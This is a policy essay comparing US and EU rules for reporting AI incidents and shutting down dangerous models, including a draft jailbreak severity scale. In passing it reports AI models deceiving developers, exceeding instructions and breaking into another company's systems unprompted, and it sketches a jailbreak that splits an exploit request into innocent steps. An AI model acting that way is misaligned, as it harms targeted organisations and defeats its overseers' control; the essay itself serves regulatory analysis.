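California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the firmest deadlines in the United States for reporting AI incidents. A developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1m. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter across the country and abroad.

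The EU's deadlines are similar. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on how bad it is. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

But these rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if somebody dies or is injured. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak that nobody has misused does not qualify, so Amazon's finding would not have triggered any of these reporting deadlines. Even if the ordinary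 15-day limit had applied from 11 June, the report would not have been due until 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown.

The federal government has no binding rule on incident reports, but it has warned AI companies not to delay them. In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within two weeks, its leaders had told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

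Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It would cover capability alarms, which SB 53 mostly does not. However, the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, and Trump has called the accord that AI leaders signed in September only "morally binding". A developer that does not report a jailbreak might anger powerful officials without breaking any federal reporting law. The group has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

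Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) found that the August framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public. According to the article, this gap became obvious after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, without anyone telling them to. State laws did not cover the incident.

A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by widening incident reporting to include deception by models and adding civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Near misses are worth collecting because a government that hears only about disasters learns too late. Punishing them could backfire, though, because if a lab expects a fine for every near miss, its staff will be tempted to decide that an incident doesn't count as one. American aviation has taken the opposite approach for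 decades. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which is a large part of why they report.

### Proposed powers to shut down a model

The break-in at Hugging Face also prompted a bill in July. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of both parties introduced the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm". This is probably the bill that the Center for American Progress calls the AI Kill Switch Act.

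Capability is a poor trigger for a shutdown. A department that looked only at what a model could do might have shut down OpenAI's Astra on the day of its release in September, even though OpenAI let only trusted testers use the model's strongest abilities.

The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on 19 November, has a better trigger because the danger must be "serious and immediate". It would let the government stop a particular model, require labs to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and allow states to keep stricter rules. But Bureau of AI notes that neither this proposal nor California's explains what evidence would be enough. The phrase would not have settled the disagreement over Amazon's finding on the night of 12 June, because some officials would have called it a serious and immediate danger and Anthropic would have called it routine security work.

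Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations on 18 November that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They would also require independent experts to test models during training, development and use, and companies to have verified plans for containing a dangerous model. The governor-elect has promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

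That last requirement could be the most useful. If a developer has already practised switching off one feature, one region or one class of customer, officials have options other than a total shutdown like the one in June. A practice run would also show which hospitals or utilities rely on the model. Developers could start practising before any law passes.

Newsom has already signed two bills that create independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. Bureau of AI sensibly points out that an external reviewer who sees only what the lab chooses to show is not independent.

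At least one of the companies supports binding rules. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 10 June calling for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Two days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter. Amodei's proposal deserves careful examination, partly because large labs can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. But such testing would have given officials more evidence to act on that Friday than phone calls from executives did.

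### From alert to recall in the European Union

The EU AI Act handles the problem in steps, each with its own standard of evidence. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It must give the facts and its reasons in writing but does not have to prove them.

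Under Article 91, the Commission can then demand documents and other information from the developer, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to the model through a programming interface or even to its source code.

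Article 93 contains the strong measures. The Commission can request fixes if the tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding, since a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department in June was similar, except that the EU procedure is set out in a public law.

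Unlike an improvised order, the sequence lets someone other than the official who imposes the restriction raise the alarm, and it tells the developer what the alarm is about before it loses its product. Its main disadvantage is that it can be slow. EU product law, which Article 94 applies to AI developers, gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authorities impose a measure. In an urgent case, the authorities can skip this wait if they hear the company soon afterwards. As worded, Article 93 also requires a completed evaluation only before a request for fixes, not before a restriction. The Commission could therefore probably act within days if it were willing to defend that reading in court. Its powers over these models took effect only on 2 August 2026, and it is not known to have restricted one yet.

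A restriction under Article 93 has no expiry date. The Commission must state its grounds, and the developer can sue, but neither safeguard requires officials to review the evidence again after a fixed period.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

None of these regimes gives officials an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. When Fable 5 came back on sale, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

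An assessor scores a jailbreak on four factors and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with chatbots an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise the level above that minimum, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it below the minimum.

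In a hypothetical report, a Dutch security company finds that a frontier model will write working attacks on file-transfer software if the user splits the request into innocent-looking steps. The method works on three of the five products the company tries, and two rival models fail at the same task. Each attack takes a skilled user about an hour. The company has told only the developer and officials in Washington and Brussels.

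| Part of the scale | What the report shows | Rough score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Working attacks that two rivals could not write | High |
| Breadth | One type of software, several products | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | An hour of skilled work for each attack | Medium |
| Discoverability | The company has kept the method private | Close to zero |

This looks like a Medium, or CJS-2, though a reasonable assessor might put it one level higher or lower. The result could change within an afternoon. If the developer finds that a third rival easily writes the same attacks, the capability gain score may fall to zero and the jailbreak's rating to CJS-0. If somebody posts the method online, the discoverability score rises to its maximum, which raises the total. If one of the attacks exploits a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, the assessor could raise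 the level for that reason alone.

Capability gain matters most and takes a long time to check properly, so on the first day an assessor should give a range. The level also assumes that the report is accurate, so a hoax describing a severe jailbreak would score CJS-4. When officials apply the decision rule, the scale helps them estimate how much harm is possible and how much of it a restriction would prevent, but they still have to estimate the probability that the report is right.

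The discoverability score is the weakest part of the draft. It falls to zero if a trusted finder keeps the method confidential, even though others may find it or may already have done so. Amazon's researchers needed at most two days to find their bypass, and a criminal who found the same one would not have announced it. The draft does give the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, but this helps only if the assessor can judge how easy it was. It would be safer to assume that others can find any method that one team found quickly.

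### Developers as judges of their own jailbreaks

Anthropic had good reasons to write the first draft. Its staff see more attempted jailbreaks of its models than anyone else, it had feedback from the government and other companies, and it has asked for criticism. It also had a strong interest in the result. If Anthropic was right in June that other models could do everything the bypass allowed, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale.

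This does not make the scale wrong, since capability gain means added capability. But the scale has no score for the government's main worry in June, that a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. An assessor could account for that worry only by using the discretion to raise the level, and an assessor who works for the developer has little reason to do so.

The rule that nobody may lower the final level offers limited protection, because the developer can still choose low scores at the start and decide which rival models to compare. The scale also compares a jailbreak with current tools, so scores may fall as the whole industry improves, even though attackers are becoming more capable. Falling scores would therefore not show that AI as a whole is getting safer.

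Rival companies would bring the opposite bias, since they may want a competitor's jailbreak to look serious. The government isn't neutral either. CAISI has the expertise to score jailbreaks, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order and would have been judging its own minister's decision.

Software security has a workable compromise in CVSS, its severity scale for software flaws. Software makers often score their own flaws, but the formula is public and outsiders can publish a different score. CVSS began with an advisory council to the US government, and an international association of security teams now maintains it. For AI, the developer and an independent tester could score each jailbreak separately, using comparison models fixed in advance. Officials could rely on the result if the two agreed, and if they differed by two levels on one of the four scores, officials would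 at least know which one to investigate.

Even a perfectly neutral CJS scale would cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It would not apply to a jailbreak that unlocked advice on biological weapons, or to a model that broke into another company without a jailbreak, as an OpenAI model did.

### One alarm in Washington and Brussels

Suppose the Dutch company sends its report on a Monday morning and the model is on sale in both the United States and the European Union. The table shows what happens next under the rules in force in December 2026. Officials in Washington treat the report as an emergency, while those in Brussels follow the ordinary procedure.

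| Time since the report | Washington | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 hours | The developer reruns the prompts. No federal law requires it to tell anyone. | The developer reruns the prompts. Nobody has been harmed, so no incident deadline starts. |
| 2–6 hours | Officials phone the developer, which wants to look cooperative and shares the prompts. | AI Office staff start informal talks with the developer. |
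| 6–12 hours | Government testers try the prompts on this model and its rivals. The August framework has no step for a model already on sale. | The Commission can formally demand documents, but has to allow time for a reply. |
| 12–24 hours | The Commerce Department can send an export-control letter that takes effect at once. | Members of the scientific panel begin to write an alert. |
| 24–72 hours | If the letter goes out, the model is offline and talks begin without a timetable. | The model stays on sale. The developer may add a filter voluntarily. |
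| Days 4–14 | The controls continue until officials choose to lift them. | The panel sends its alert, and the AI Office consults national representatives about testing. |
| After day 14 | No date forces a review. | A compulsory restriction becomes possible once the developer has had its ten working days. |

The US government can act before anyone knows whether a report is serious, and it has no obligation to check afterward. The EU must justify each step, and an attacker could use the jailbreak for two weeks in the meantime. Neither has a standard intermediate measure for the first night, such as a 72-hour order to switch off the affected feature for unvetted users.

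On the invented figures from the earlier worked example, two weeks of waiting in Brussels and an eighteen-day suspension in Washington would be mistakes of about the same size. The alarm had a 7.5% chance of being right, and the narrow restriction cost on average $32.5m a day less than waiting and $22.5m a day less than full suspension. If nobody learned anything in the meantime, the wait would therefore cost about $455m more than the narrow restriction, and the suspension about $405m more.

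In practice people learn more about an alarm over time, which makes the lack of a review date in Washington worse. If testers found on Tuesday that the alarm was minor, a model still on sale in Europe would have lost no revenue, while the American suspension would go on costing $50m a day until somebody ended it. If they found that the danger was real, the Commission could invoke the exception for urgent cases. Nobody has yet seen officials try to use that exception, and the European procedure depends on whether they are brave enough to do so.

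### Whether fixed triggers miss new dangers

A rule that lists its triggers in advance covers only what its drafters thought of. SB 53 had been law for less than a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and no state's rules covered the incident. The test in the June executive order is for cyber ability, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions. A model with ordinary hacking skills and a strong tendency to deceive might never qualify for federal review.

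Lawmakers can reply that a trigger does not have to name the danger. WHO's questions about outbreaks work before anyone knows the cause, and the EU's scientific panel needs only a concrete, identifiable risk of any kind. A law could also combine a list of known dangers with a general category for anything else that seems equally serious. SB 53 already covers deception by models, which would have seemed far-fetched in most statutes a few years earlier.

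This reply is only partly convincing, because a more general trigger depends more on somebody's judgement. "Serious and immediate danger" covers any new threat, but it also leaves an official free to act after misjudging a familiar one. Developers also need to know in advance what will get their product withdrawn, which they can't learn from such a general phrase.

Stronger measures should probably require stronger evidence. A vague suspicion is enough to demand documents, preserve logs or rerun prompts, since doing so by mistake does little harm. A total shutdown should require either a specific finding, such as two independent testers reproducing a jailbreak that produces results rival models can't match, or the agreement of a second body within a few days. A new kind of danger could then always be investigated, and stronger measures could follow if the evidence held up.

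Full discretion did not work especially well in June either, when officials could not settle on one condition for restoring the models.

### Whether standing powers invite overuse

Some people fear that a government with a shutdown power will find reasons to use it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other, or blocking a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in open conflict with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. Officials can misuse a standing power without issuing an order, because the threat of one may be enough to make a developer comply.

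However, the government used export law in June and did not need a new power. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described an administration that opposed AI regulation in principle while shaping the industry through company-by-company interventions without clear rules. Refusing to create an emergency power still leaves officials able to act in an emergency, under whichever statute has the fewest limits.

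The ten emergency directives that CISA closed in January 2026 had been issued over about six years, so having the power ready did not lead the agency to issue orders every month. That is mildly reassuring, although the orders disrupted the government's own offices rather than private companies.

The Center for American Progress distrusts this administration but accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the June order may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to attach conditions to the power, including compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

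Court review would be a change, because export law exempts most such decisions from it. A congressional override would probably be less useful in an emergency, because Congress rarely acts within days and a president can veto its attempts to overturn an order. Developers would have better protection if an order ended after two weeks unless a judge or an independent panel extended it.

The Center for American Progress also argues that the conditions should apply "regardless of the authority used", and any new law would need this provision. Suppose Congress let the Department of Homeland Security suspend a model for 14 days, with published reasons and a hearing, but left export law unchanged. An official with weak evidence could avoid the hearing by asking the Commerce Department to send another letter with no end date, so the new law would bind only officials who were already willing to explain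 their decisions.
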